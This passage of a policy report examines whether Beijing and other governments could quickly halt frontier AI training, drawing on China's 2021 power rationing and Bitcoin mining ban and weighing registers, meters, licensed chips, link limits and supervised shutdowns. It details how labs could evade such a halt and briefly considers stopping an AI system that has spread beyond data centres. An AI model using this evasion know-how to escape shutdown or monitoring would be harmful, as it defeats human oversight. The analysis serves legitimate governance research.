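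Compliance was also uneven. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that smaller apps kept running and that ByteDance sent its users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app it owns. During a halt, ByteDance could likewise close a well-known training project and continue similar work in a less visible part of the company. Officials would have to monitor all of the company's computing, along with labs too small to attract much attention.

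### Who owns the computing

China's biggest cloud companies also develop AI. Alibaba trains the Qwen models and had about a third of the mainland cloud market in 2025. Huawei had roughly a sixth and Tencent about a tenth, and both have their own models. ByteDance trains the Doubao models and sells computing through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. If the CAC ordered Alibaba's cloud business to cut off Qwen, it would be asking a company to cut off its own lab, as with Google and Google DeepMind.

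Enforcement through cloud providers is more useful against independent labs. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, and has supplied it with computing. Alibaba would lose a customer by suspending Moonshot, but the two also compete, so it might not mind a pause in Moonshot's work. It would be less willing to suspend Moonshot if it also had to stop work on its own Qwen models.

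DeepSeek is harder to reach through a supplier. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in under two months. Officials would therefore need to order DeepSeek itself to stop, or act through whoever supplies its buildings and electricity. They would also have to look for clusters much smaller than those of the leading American labs.

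Huawei also designs the Ascend chips that Beijing wants Chinese labs to use instead of Nvidia's, and SMIC, a partly state-owned manufacturer, makes most of them. Beijing could stop new chip deliveries by instructing Huawei, SMIC, other domestic chip designers and the customs service. It would not need a foreign foundry's cooperation.

The state controls China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, the three main telecom operators, and the Communist Party effectively chooses their leaders. The companies own large data centers and train their own models. In 2024 China Mobile opened a center in Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, with about 20,000 AI chips. Beijing could stop the operators' training more easily than anyone else's, but the leading private labs get most of their computing elsewhere. The operators also carry the country's internet traffic and could disconnect a private data center, but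 that would not necessarily stop a training run inside it.

Local governments and their partners have built many public computing centers. Companies announced more than 500 data-center projects in 2023 and 2024, and by some Chinese media estimates up to 80 per cent of the new capacity stood idle. Much of it is in scattered clusters with mixed or older chips, so it is poorly suited to a very large training run. But a lab that needed only a few thousand good chips might find them there after its usual provider cut it off.

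MIIT and the telecom operators are working on a national network to sell this spare capacity, and they aim to connect public computing centers to it by 2028. Officials could then see who was renting chips across much of the country and use a central booking system to refuse a lab's orders at every connected center at once. For now, they would have to contact each center separately.

### Computing abroad

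Many Chinese labs do some of their training abroad to use Nvidia chips they cannot buy in China. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, and that DeepSeek, unusually, trained in China. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud company called Aolani.

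Each B200 has a bit more than twice the computing power of an H100. At 40 per cent of their rated peak, 36,000 B200s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight and a half hours. A Chinese halt that covered only domestic data centers would therefore leave ByteDance with enough computing power for frontier training.

Beijing cannot order a Malaysian data center to switch off its machines. The Cybersecurity Law applies to networks in mainland China, which, CSET notes, excludes Hong Kong and Macao. The Data Security Law reaches further because it lets China punish data handling abroad that harms its national security. Regulators could also stop a lab from sending important data out of the country, but this would be little use once the data was already abroad.

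Chinese officials would do better to put pressure on the parent company. ByteDance's founders and most of its engineers have strong ties to China, and staff in Beijing can stop a training run in Malaysia with the same remote tools they use to manage it. The company would have good reason to obey an order that clearly covered its foreign computing. Checking compliance would be much harder, because officials cannot send inspectors to a foreign data center without permission, and a subsidiary could rent chips under another name. Officials might need help from the host country or from the American companies that supplied the chips.

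The November 2026 US rule on cloud access for Chinese companies could make a halt easier for Beijing to enforce. If the rule pushed Chinese labs out of Southeast Asia, they would do more of their training on domestic chips, over which Chinese regulators have more control.

### Local governments and rival ministries

The central government relies on local officials to carry out many of its orders, and those officials have a stake in AI. Cities have lent money to data centers, given them cheap land and invested in labs. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has received money from state-backed funds in Beijing, Hangzhou and other cities. If a halt left these investments worthless, local governments would bear part of the loss.

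Local officials could resist quietly, for example by closing a data center's best-known AI cluster but accepting the owner's claim that the other machines were doing weather forecasts. The Emergency Response Law makes county governments the first to respond, so the officials who had attracted a data center might also have to close it. The State Council could take over a serious case, but it would need enough technical staff to inspect sites across the country.

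The central ministries also want different things from the AI industry. The CAC concentrates on security and political control, while MIIT wants strong technology companies. The NDRC plans the country's computing hubs, and the Commerce Ministry has to consider trade with the United States. These aims can conflict. The quick changes in policy on the H200 suggest officials had trouble choosing between better chips for Chinese labs now and more customers for Huawei.

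Disputes between agencies would matter most before a halt began. The Ministry of Science and Technology might argue for exempting basic research, and MIIT might want to protect factories that use AI. A regulator could stop a public chatbot under its own rules, but it would probably not risk stopping the whole industry without approval from the top leadership. Xi Jinping heads the Party commissions that oversee cybersecurity and national security, so he could settle the dispute and make one agency responsible for the halt.

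### Could Beijing halt its labs in days?

A halt could be quick because the most important labs belong to a few companies with a great deal to lose. Officials could summon ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Moonshot and a few others on the same morning. The Didi and Nvidia cases suggest that the companies would start to comply within hours or days, even without a published order. Their engineers could pause a training run at its last checkpoint, and police or technical inspectors could then move into their offices and data centers. Beijing would not have to worry much about an early court ruling or a hostile legislature.

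This argument is convincing for large companies' main training runs. A few days would not be enough to find every smaller cluster, check the chips abroad or stop people from running Qwen and DeepSeek models they have already downloaded.

Beijing's own ambitions are one reason to doubt that it would enforce a halt. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for the adoption of AI agents and similar applications of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The government has also created an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. A halt would require Beijing to give up one of its main economic and military goals, which removing a ride-hailing app or a companion chatbot does not. If Chinese leaders believed that American labs would continue, they might reject a halt, or stop public services while letting selected labs train in secret.

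Chinese leaders take some AI risks seriously. The national emergency plan published in February 2025 lists AI among the risks officials should monitor, and Xi has called for AI to remain safe and controllable. A serious accident in China could therefore quickly make leaders more willing to order a halt. If scientists issued a warning but there was no visible damage, the ministries would probably discuss it for months before any halt.

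Managers of Chinese labs know how much Beijing wants them to catch up with American competitors. If officials privately asked them to pause without saying which training runs to stop, when inspectors would arrive or whether foreign data centers counted, some managers might conclude that Beijing only wanted them to continue more discreetly.

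## China's power cut-offs and the 2021 shutdown of cryptocurrency mining

The Chinese government can cut off a large electricity customer more easily than the US government can, because the state owns the grid companies and officials already keep lists of customers to restrict in a shortage. In 2021 it used this control to close most of the world's largest Bitcoin mining industry in just over five weeks. Some miners returned secretly within months, and many others moved their machines abroad. In an AI halt, officials would have fewer, larger sites to find, but they would be stopping an industry that Beijing wants to grow.

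### Who can order a cut-off

Two companies owned by the central government deliver most of China's electricity. China Southern Power Grid serves five southern provinces, including Guangdong, and State Grid serves most of the rest. The main exception is western Inner Mongolia, where the regional government owns the grid. That area has many large data centers, including China Mobile's center in Hohhot, so Beijing would need the regional government's cooperation to cut their power.

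Chinese customers have some protection against losing power. The State Council's *Regulations on Electric Power Supply and Consumption* (1996, since amended) require grid companies to supply power continuously while the system is working normally. A company can cut off a customer whose bill is 30 days overdue, or one that seriously breaks the rules, for example by exceeding its quota. None of the grounds for a cut-off concerns what a customer uses its computers for. The company normally has to give written notice three to seven days ahead and a second warning 30 minutes before the cut.

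Officials have much more freedom when electricity is short. They can then carry out planned rationing, called "orderly electricity use" in China, under the National Development and Reform Commission's *电力负荷管理办法（2023 年版）* (2023), or Measures for the Management of Electricity Load. Provincial officials prepare a plan every year, and city and county officials decide which customers must reduce their demand and by how much. The provincial government decides when to start the plan, and the grid company carries it out.

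The plan must normally cover at least 30 per cent of the area's highest recorded demand, in six steps of 5 per cent. Shenzhen's demand has peaked at 24 GW, so the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *深圳市 2026 年电力负荷管理实施方案* has to list customers using about 7.2 GW. Each step removes about 1.2 GW, slightly more than a 1 GW AI campus uses. Cutting power in steps reduces the danger of a sudden loss of demand.

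Illegal projects come first on the list, along with companies in industries that the NDRC has classed as restricted or due for elimination. Homes, hospitals, banks, telecommunications, military industry and key national projects get priority protection. Customers normally receive at least a day's notice. If a customer ignores its limit, the grid company can reduce the customer's supply by remote control and, in serious cases, disconnect the customer after reporting to the government.

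The government wants this remote system to eventually cover every customer connected at 10,000 volts or more (6,000 in some places). That would include fairly small AI clusters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would need about 3 MW at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and a customer using that much power would normally have such a connection.

But rationing is lawful only if demand still exceeds supply after officials have tried other measures, such as paying customers to use less. The rules also forbid officials to misuse power cuts. If there were plenty of electricity, a halt would need another legal basis, such as the Emergency Response Law, which allows officials to take control of electricity supplies. Officials could also instruct the grid companies privately and provide the legal justification later, much as they did with the miners.

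### The factory cuts of autumn 2021

In the autumn of 2021 coal became very expensive while the government limited what power plants could charge, so many Chinese plants lost money on every unit of electricity they sold. Some provinces were also missing their energy-saving targets and restricted factories to meet them. By late September about 20 provinces were rationing power.

Many factories had to stop almost immediately. Unimicron, a Taiwanese circuit-board maker that supplies Apple, announced on 26 September that three of its Chinese subsidiaries had stopped production at noon that day and would stay closed until the end of the month. Other restrictions lasted longer. Yunnan province ordered producers of industrial silicon to limit monthly output to a tenth of August's level for the rest of the year.

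The cuts were costly. Goldman Sachs estimated that they affected up to 44 per cent of China's industrial activity, and it lowered its forecast for the country's growth that year from 8.2 to 7.8 per cent. The cuts were also dangerous when they came without warning. In Liaoning province, 23 workers at a metal-casting factory went to hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning after a power cut stopped the ventilation. Many homes in the north-east also lost power, although rationing plans are supposed to protect them.

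Shanghai had more time to prepare. Its grid company drafted a winter plan, which the city government approved, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于印发《2021 年四季度及迎峰度冬上海市有序用电方案》的通知* (2021). The city expected demand of up to 34.5 GW in extreme cold but had at most 30 GW of supply. It planned first to pay customers to use less, then to restrict companies that used a lot of energy or polluted heavily, and never to cut off homes.

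The national government dealt with the cause by letting prices rise. In October 2021 it allowed the wholesale price of coal power to move 20 per cent above or below a reference price and removed the upper limit for heavy industrial users (Mizuho Bank, *国家発展改革委員会、石炭火力発電卸価格の変動幅を拡大*). The 2023 load rules also forbid officials from indiscriminately rationing power to all customers in the name of energy-saving targets, which looks like a response to the 2021 cut-offs.

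Chinese officials can stop a factory's power within a day, at least when they have already listed it for cut-offs and can point to a shortage. A cut aimed at AI would take much less electricity from the wider economy than cutting off factories, since data centers of all kinds use less than 2 per cent of China's power. It would mainly harm the people and companies that depend on the computers.

### How officials closed the mines

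Bitcoin miners use computers to compete at guessing a number. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new bitcoins. Each machine makes trillions of guesses a second, so electricity is a miner's main running cost. Chinese miners gathered in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, where coal power was cheap, and many moved to Sichuan and Yunnan in the rainy season to use surplus hydropower. Some local governments offered them low electricity prices and tax breaks.

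On 21 May 2021 the State Council's financial stability committee promised to "crack down" on Bitcoin mining and trading. Inner Mongolia, which had missed its energy targets, had already told cryptocurrency mines to close by the end of April. On 25 May Inner Mongolia proposed penalties for data centers and power plants that helped miners. On 9 June Changji, a prefecture in Xinjiang, ordered miners in one industrial park to shut down by 2 p.m. that day.

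Officials in Sichuan relied on power companies to find cryptocurrency miners and disconnect them. Early in June 2021, the provincial energy bureau asked state-owned power companies how many mines they supplied and what a shutdown would cost the hydropower industry, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining*. CoinDesk reported that State Grid then identified 26 suspected mining companies. On 18 June the province ordered power companies to cut off all 26 by 20 June. Power companies also had to look for other miners among their customers and disconnect them immediately, and local governments had until 25 June to report back.

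The order took effect before everyone knew it was real. The energy bureau told Caixin Global (2021) on the Friday that it was still checking whether the documents circulating online were genuine. A former miner told AFP that they had "closed everything" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021).

Most of the 26 mining companies were easy to find because they had registered with the government and moved to approved industrial zones. Smaller mines that bought power privately from small hydropower plants were harder to reach, according to The Block. Cutting off the registered companies also gave others a reason not to register next time. A government that wants to know where its AI clusters are should consider that labs might avoid registering them for the same reason.

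The national rules came later, in a joint notice that eleven authorities signed on 3 September and published on the 24th. It banned new mines and called for existing ones to close faster. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) explains that the notice barred power plants, especially small hydropower plants, from supplying miners either over the grid or through dedicated lines. The notice also provided for higher electricity prices for mines and forbade miners to pose as data centers. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the government would consider the ban on new mines when it assessed officials' performance on saving energy.

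The NDRC formally added cryptocurrency mining to the industries due for elimination at the end of the year, six months after the big power cuts. This meant miners would be among the first to lose power in any rationing. Courts also refused to enforce contracts connected with mining, which left miners with little legal protection.

### Measuring the shutdown

The best figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research center that tracks the hashrate, the number of guesses all miners together make each second. China had 75.5 per cent of the world total in September 2019, when the center's records begin. Its share was already falling before the crackdown and stood at 46 per cent in April 2021 (Fortune, 2021).

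| Share of world Bitcoin mining, per cent | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46 | about 0 | 21.1 |
| United States | 16.8 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Russia | 6.8 | 11.2 | 4.7 |

The researchers estimate these shares using location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their guesses and divide the rewards. The pools can see the internet address each miner connects from. Four pools provided data for the August figures, so the sample does not cover all mining. A miner can also appear to be in another country by connecting through a foreign server. Ireland and Germany had surprisingly high shares, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

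This weakness matters most for the August figure, which put mining in China at zero. In September the figure was 30.5 EH/s, or 22.3 per cent of the world total. Miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) concludes that many had probably kept running all along, hidden behind foreign servers, and went back to local ones once they felt safer, since a slow connection reduces a miner's income.

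But many machines did stop. The worldwide hashrate, which can be estimated from Bitcoin's public ledger without knowing where the miners are, fell by 38 per cent in June. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, notes that this roughly matched China's share before the crackdown and suggests that Chinese miners stopped at about the same time. If China still had 46 per cent of the hashrate in early June and nothing changed elsewhere, about five-sixths of its mining stopped. The worldwide rate reached its lowest point on 27 June, 37 days after the committee's statement.

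Some of that mining soon restarted in secret. China's share in January 2022 works out at about 40 EH/s (40 million trillion guesses a second), perhaps half of what it had in April 2021. A good mining machine of the time made 95 trillion guesses a second and used 3.25 kilowatts. At that efficiency, the hidden miners would have had about 420,000 machines using roughly 1.4 GW, and older machines would have needed more power. A very large AI campus uses as much electricity, but 1.4 GW is less than a thousandth of China's generating capacity, and the miners had spread it over many small sites.

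Some miners used power sources outside the grid, and others used electricity at state companies. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021) reported that inspectors had started looking for miners at these companies in Zhejiang and Jiangsu provinces. In June 2022, a year after the power cuts, Shanghai told data center operators to look for miners among their customers and sign a pledge not to take part in mining, or face higher electricity prices (the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委 市发展改革委关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022)).

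Many miners responded to the ban by shipping their machines abroad. One in Sichuan told the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, that "the exit window is closing", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down*. Some of the machines went to Kazakhstan, where mining grew until October. Power shortages then forced miners there to suspend work, and the government raised their taxes. By 21 December the worldwide hashrate, the total computing power used for mining, was almost back to its level before the ban. The ban had reduced mining in China but delayed its growth worldwide by only about six months.

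### Would the same method stop AI training?

A mining machine needs only electricity and a modest internet connection, and it works as well alone as beside 10,000 others. Miners could therefore divide a large mine among dozens of sheds without losing much income. A lab that scattered its chips this way would lose the fast connections that a large training run needs. That difference makes an AI halt easier to enforce than the mining ban, because inspectors could concentrate on buildings with thousands of connected chips.

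But those buildings don't have to be enormous. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would have used only about 3 MW, roughly as much as a medium-sized factory. If officials missed as much electricity in an AI halt as they did in the mining ban, the missed electricity could power more than 400 such clusters. Few labs could get the chips to fill them, but one or two would be enough to break the halt. Grid records would therefore be much more useful for finding the largest new sites than for finding every cluster able to train a dangerous model.

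Mining machines are also much easier to move than AI chips. A typical one weighs about 15 kilograms and can run in a warehouse cooled by large fans. A modern rack of 72 Nvidia chips weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling and more than 100 kilowatts of power. Moving thousands of these chips abroad would take months, and customs officers could stop them at the border. But a lab can instead copy its model to a foreign data center in hours and rent computing there, as some Chinese labs already do. China would keep the hardware, but training could resume abroad much sooner than mining did.

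Companies that train AI are easier to identify than cryptocurrency miners were. Anyone with cheap power could mine anonymously and sell the coins immediately. A frontier lab needs specialists and thousands of expensive chips, and it earns nothing from a secret model until somebody uses it. Officials already know the leading Chinese labs, so they would know whose electricity to cut.

An AI lab's compliance would be harder to verify than a miner's. Miners had to pretend that their mines were data centers, but a lab's cluster already is one, and it may also do lawful work that looks the same as banned training on an electricity meter. Bitcoin's public ledger let anyone see within days that a large share of the world's miners had gone offline. AI training leaves no such record, so officials would have to inspect the sites, and foreign governments would have little evidence beyond what Beijing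 told them.

A power cut would also take longer to stop some AI sites. Many data centers have diesel generators, which the police or the owner might have to turn off too. Few miners paid for backup power, because an interruption cost them only the income from those hours. Some future AI sites may depend less on the grid, because in 2025 the government began to encourage wind and solar plants to supply single customers through dedicated lines. Sichuan's small hydropower plants had supplied hidden mines in a similar way. A halt would need separate orders to the owners of plants that supply sites directly.

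The greatest difference is political. The government said mining used a lot of energy and contributed little to the economy, and closing it helped officials meet their energy targets. AI, by contrast, is a national priority. Shanghai's plan for the winter of 2024–25 gives "strategic emerging industries", which include AI, priority for electricity in a shortage (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海市经济信息化委关于印发《2024 年上海市迎峰度冬有序用电方案》的通知*, 2025). Under current policy, the labs would be among the last customers to lose power.

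Some local officials protected miners even though Beijing did not support mining. Bloomberg (2021) reported in November that the Communist Party had expelled Xiao Yi, a former official in Jiangxi province, for taking bribes and supporting mining companies against government policy. A court later sentenced him to life in prison. An official who protected an AI cluster might expect more sympathy, especially if the cluster produced a model that Beijing was proud of.

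To make a halt credible, the NDRC could reclassify frontier training from a protected industry to one due for elimination, as it did with mining. Local officials would then know that protecting a lab could end their careers. The NDRC would have to distinguish training from the many uses of AI that the government still wanted, a distinction it never had to make for Bitcoin. The NDRC took about six months after Sichuan's power cuts to reclassify mining, and the ministries that support AI would probably slow this decision further.

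## Shutdown systems that could be built in advance

Several researchers have proposed systems that would suit a halt better than the measures described so far, which were not designed to stop AI training. Most of these proposals are meant to enforce a treaty led by the United States and China, but a single government could install much of the equipment at home. The parts ready today are fairly simple: a register of clusters, electricity meters, and inspectors who watch a data center shut down. Chips that stop by themselves would require less cooperation, but they are unlikely to be widespread before the 2030s.

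Two papers grade how ready the technology is. Barnett and colleagues rate a measure "high" if it faces no technological hurdles, "medium" if it needs significant work, and "low" if it has no working prototype. Ansari uses four grades, from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

| Measure | Barnett and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and clusters | High for tracking shipments, medium for moving chips to declared sites | Near-term |
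| Power metering | High, as part of monitoring at the data center | Deployable now for rough detection |
| Chips that need a licence | Low | Requires research and development |
| Limits on links between chips | High if the data center applies them | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it |
| Inspections on site | High | Deployable now |

The two sets of grades are not fully independent, because Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues for some of them.

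### A register of large clusters

Officials can stop a cluster quickly only if they know where it is. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each country 120 days to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. The list would record each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, any serial numbers and how the chips are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips. A broken chip would stay on the list until inspectors certified its destruction, which would make it harder to write off a working chip as scrap.

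Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger building and use them remotely. The draft also asks countries to avoid housing AI chips with ordinary computers, which would make it easier to shut down a lab's chips without affecting a hospital's computers.

In a domestic version, a national agency would keep the register. The register would let officials prepare orders for the right sites in advance, though it would not stop any chips itself. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate the large data centers in days or weeks. They also consider a phased version, with 10 days for clusters above 100,000 H100s and another 30 for those above 10,000. The phases would match the government's capacity to search, but would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

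*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of them, but it was looking for large sites and relying on public sources. A government that can demand sales records should do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect that about a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for.

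Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the owner of a hidden chip could decline to install the software needed to reply, so the method works best for new chips designed not to run without it.

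A complete register would also be useful to a foreign saboteur, so the agency would have to guard it well.

### Meters and cloud records as evidence

Cloud providers and utilities can help enforce a halt without cutting off anyone's service, because their records can show whether a lab stopped when the government ordered it to. These records would fill a gap because, according to Ansari, rules and voluntary schemes in the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on computing figures that labs report themselves.

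If a lab rents its chips, the provider's records of chip-hours, power and network traffic could show within hours that the chips had stopped running. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials check compliance remotely, and these records would be an obvious source of evidence. Officials would need them from every company that rents chips to the lab.

When a lab owns its data center, the electricity meter may be the only outside record of activity there. A meter can't distinguish training from other computing, but this doesn't matter in a complete shutdown, when the site should be doing no computing at all.

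A single meter at a campus's substation could show that giant runs had stopped, but small runs are harder to rule out. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, H100s need about 970 megawatt-hours to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A 1 GW campus uses that much in about an hour, but fewer than 1,000 chips could reach the same limit in a month while drawing about 1.4 MW. The lighting, storage and cooling still running on a 1 GW campus during a halt could easily use more than that. To exclude a small run, the agency would need meters on individual halls or racks, installed beforehand and sealed against tampering.

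The generators would need meters too, or a lab could switch to them from the grid and appear idle. The gas supplier's records and sensors on the cables between racks would provide further checks. To cheat, a lab would then have to deceive several companies or persuade them to lie, which is much riskier than falsifying its own report.

Power readings can also raise false alarms if the halt allows some work to continue. Ansari found no published study of how often other computing is mistaken for training. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends investigating suspicious results before taking enforcement action. In a halt, an inspector could visit the lab the same day, and if the lab refused entry, officials could turn to its suppliers.

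### Chips that need a licence

A government could stop chips more directly if the chips needed a regularly renewed licence to work. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads thousands of small security circuits across a chip. Each circuit controls some logic that the chip needs and has an allowance that runs down as the chip computes.

To refill the allowance, the chip generates a random number and the licensing authority returns a licence for it, signed with a secret key. The circuits check the signature against a matching public key the manufacturer has built into the chip. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. If the allowance reaches zero, the circuits block their part of the chip and it stops working properly. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use only half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

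The authority would start a halt by refusing to renew the chips' licences. It would not need help from the lab, the cloud provider or the utility, but it would have to wait for the current allowance to run out. If the allowance covered a day of full-speed computing, a busy cluster would stop within a day, while a monthly allowance could let a training run finish. But with short licences, a fault at the licensing authority could stop every licensed chip in the country by the next day.

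Ansari describes a gentler version that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. This has a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock. But 1 per cent is too much for a halt. A campus with 700,000 H100s would still have the computing power of 7,000, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days if the slowdown affected every part of the work equally.

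*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes licences in a plan for a "Compute Pause Button". The plan would also cap the number of operations, so that hardware stops automatically at a set total. A limit on a whole training run is difficult to translate into a cap on one chip. If 100,000 chips share a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, each performs 10¹⁹, which takes an H100 about seven hours. A chip used to answer customers' questions would reach the same cap within a day or so, and the authority would have to decide whether to renew its allowance.

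The main obstacle is the stock of chips already in use. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. But Scher and colleagues think modifying old chips could take one to two years if officials already know where the chips are. Current H100s have counters that track their operations, but the makers designed these to find faults. Ansari considers them the weakest option because the chip's owner may be able to access them through the chip's basic control software.

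According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an overview of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. A domestic halt could need less protection than a treaty, since a government can inspect its own labs and prosecute anyone who tampers with a chip. In either case, the secret key would need strong protection because a thief could use it to issue licences. If the matching public key is permanently wired into the chips, the government might have to replace the chips after a theft.

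### Limits on the links between chips

A government could also slow the connections between chips. Training depends on those connections far more than inference does, so slowing them could make large training runs impractical while still letting customers use existing models.

One proposal would build a limit on communication speed into the chip. The chip would communicate quickly only with a fixed group of approved chips, and at less than 1 gigabyte a second with anything else. No such chip exists. Another option is to slow the data center's network. The operator would install slower cables and switches kept in storage, and inspectors would control seals that stop anyone from putting the fast ones back. Changing the switches' settings instead might take minutes, but the operator could undo it just as quickly. Replacing thousands of cables would probably take days or weeks.

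The slowdown could still be large if inspectors left the connections within each rack alone but made those between racks too slow for training. A rack of 72 Nvidia B200 chips has roughly the computing power of 160 H100s, so on its own it would need about six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The whole 1 GW campus, working together, would need about an hour.

Limits on link speed could become less effective as methods for training over slow connections improve. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but Barnett notes that leading AI companies are also publishing research on such methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues include link limits in their plan but doubt that the limits will remain useful. Reinforcement learning also weakens the limits, because much of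 it consists of inference. Nobody has published a figure for how slow the links must be to prevent frontier training without also stopping legitimate scientific computing.

### Switching off under supervision

If no other method gives enough certainty, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch off the chips and inspectors to keep checking that they are off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the reliable fallback, because an operator can cut power to all the chips in a building from a single point.

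The shutoff point has to cut off the batteries and generators as well as the grid. The agency would also need trained inspectors, cameras, seals and a written procedure for saving checkpoints and activity records before the cut. The operator would turn off the power, and the inspectors would seal the switch. With everyone already at the site, this could take from a few minutes to a few hours. The draft suggests choosing sites that an inspection team can reach within 12 hours of an international airport.

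Governments already supervise other industries this closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors present. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that use more than 10 MW. Placing two inspectors at each would take at most 2,650 people. Continuous coverage would take several times as many, but one country would need inspectors only for its own data centers, and some data centers of this size contain no AI chips.

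Inspectors with access to a lab's computers could steal its models or trade secrets. The draft forbids inspectors at training sites to remove data or storage devices. A domestic law would need a similar rule, with penalties, because a government might be tempted to copy a model it had declared too dangerous to run.

A supervised shutdown also fails if the model is already running somewhere else. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system confined to data centers, but they are unsure whether anyone could stop one that had spread across personal computers. The last resorts they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse. Either would do enormous damage, which is a good reason to have ordinary shutdown systems ready in advance.

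### Where enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten define a method's "enforcement breaking point" as the cluster size below which it stops working. They conclude that as the permitted size falls, the search for hidden clusters fails first, because smaller clusters leave fewer traces. Officials can still watch a known site or track a new chip from the factory.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on the small building that houses it. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size.

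The table combines these findings with the rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Can outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Most it could do in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, and it is difficult to hide | 7 hours | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10,000 | Mostly, unless someone hides it deliberately | 3 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1,000 | Doubtful | 29 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
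| 100 | Hardly | 9½ months | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

If a government could find only clusters above 10,000 H100s, a hidden cluster just below that size could, in a year, do about a quarter of the computing used to train Grok 4. To enforce the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the government would have to find clusters as small as about 100 H100s. Scher and colleagues admit that the search becomes uncertain at 1,000 chips and may be quite difficult below 100.

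Other plans set limits that are easier to enforce. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, two other proposals for stopping the development of superintelligence, set the limit at 10²⁷. Both also cap cluster speed, at the equivalent of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s respectively, which is about the size at which clusters become visible from outside. But a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a training run twice as large as Grok 4's. Anyone who thinks current models are already close to dangerous would have to accept weaker enforcement in exchange for a stricter limit.

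The 10,000-chip threshold is uncertain because it rests mainly on the one satellite test, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. A domestic government can also question technicians, inspect utility records and send in the police. Those powers probably lower the threshold for a domestic halt, though China's hidden Bitcoin mines suggest they may not lower it very far. A cluster of 100 H100s uses about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of such customers. Deliberate concealment raises the threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

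Falling compute needs make the problem worse every year. A model that needs a 100,000-chip cluster today would need only 100 chips in a little over six years at the slowest rate Barnett cites, or in about 20 months at the fastest. Newer chips will also fit the same computing power into a smaller building.

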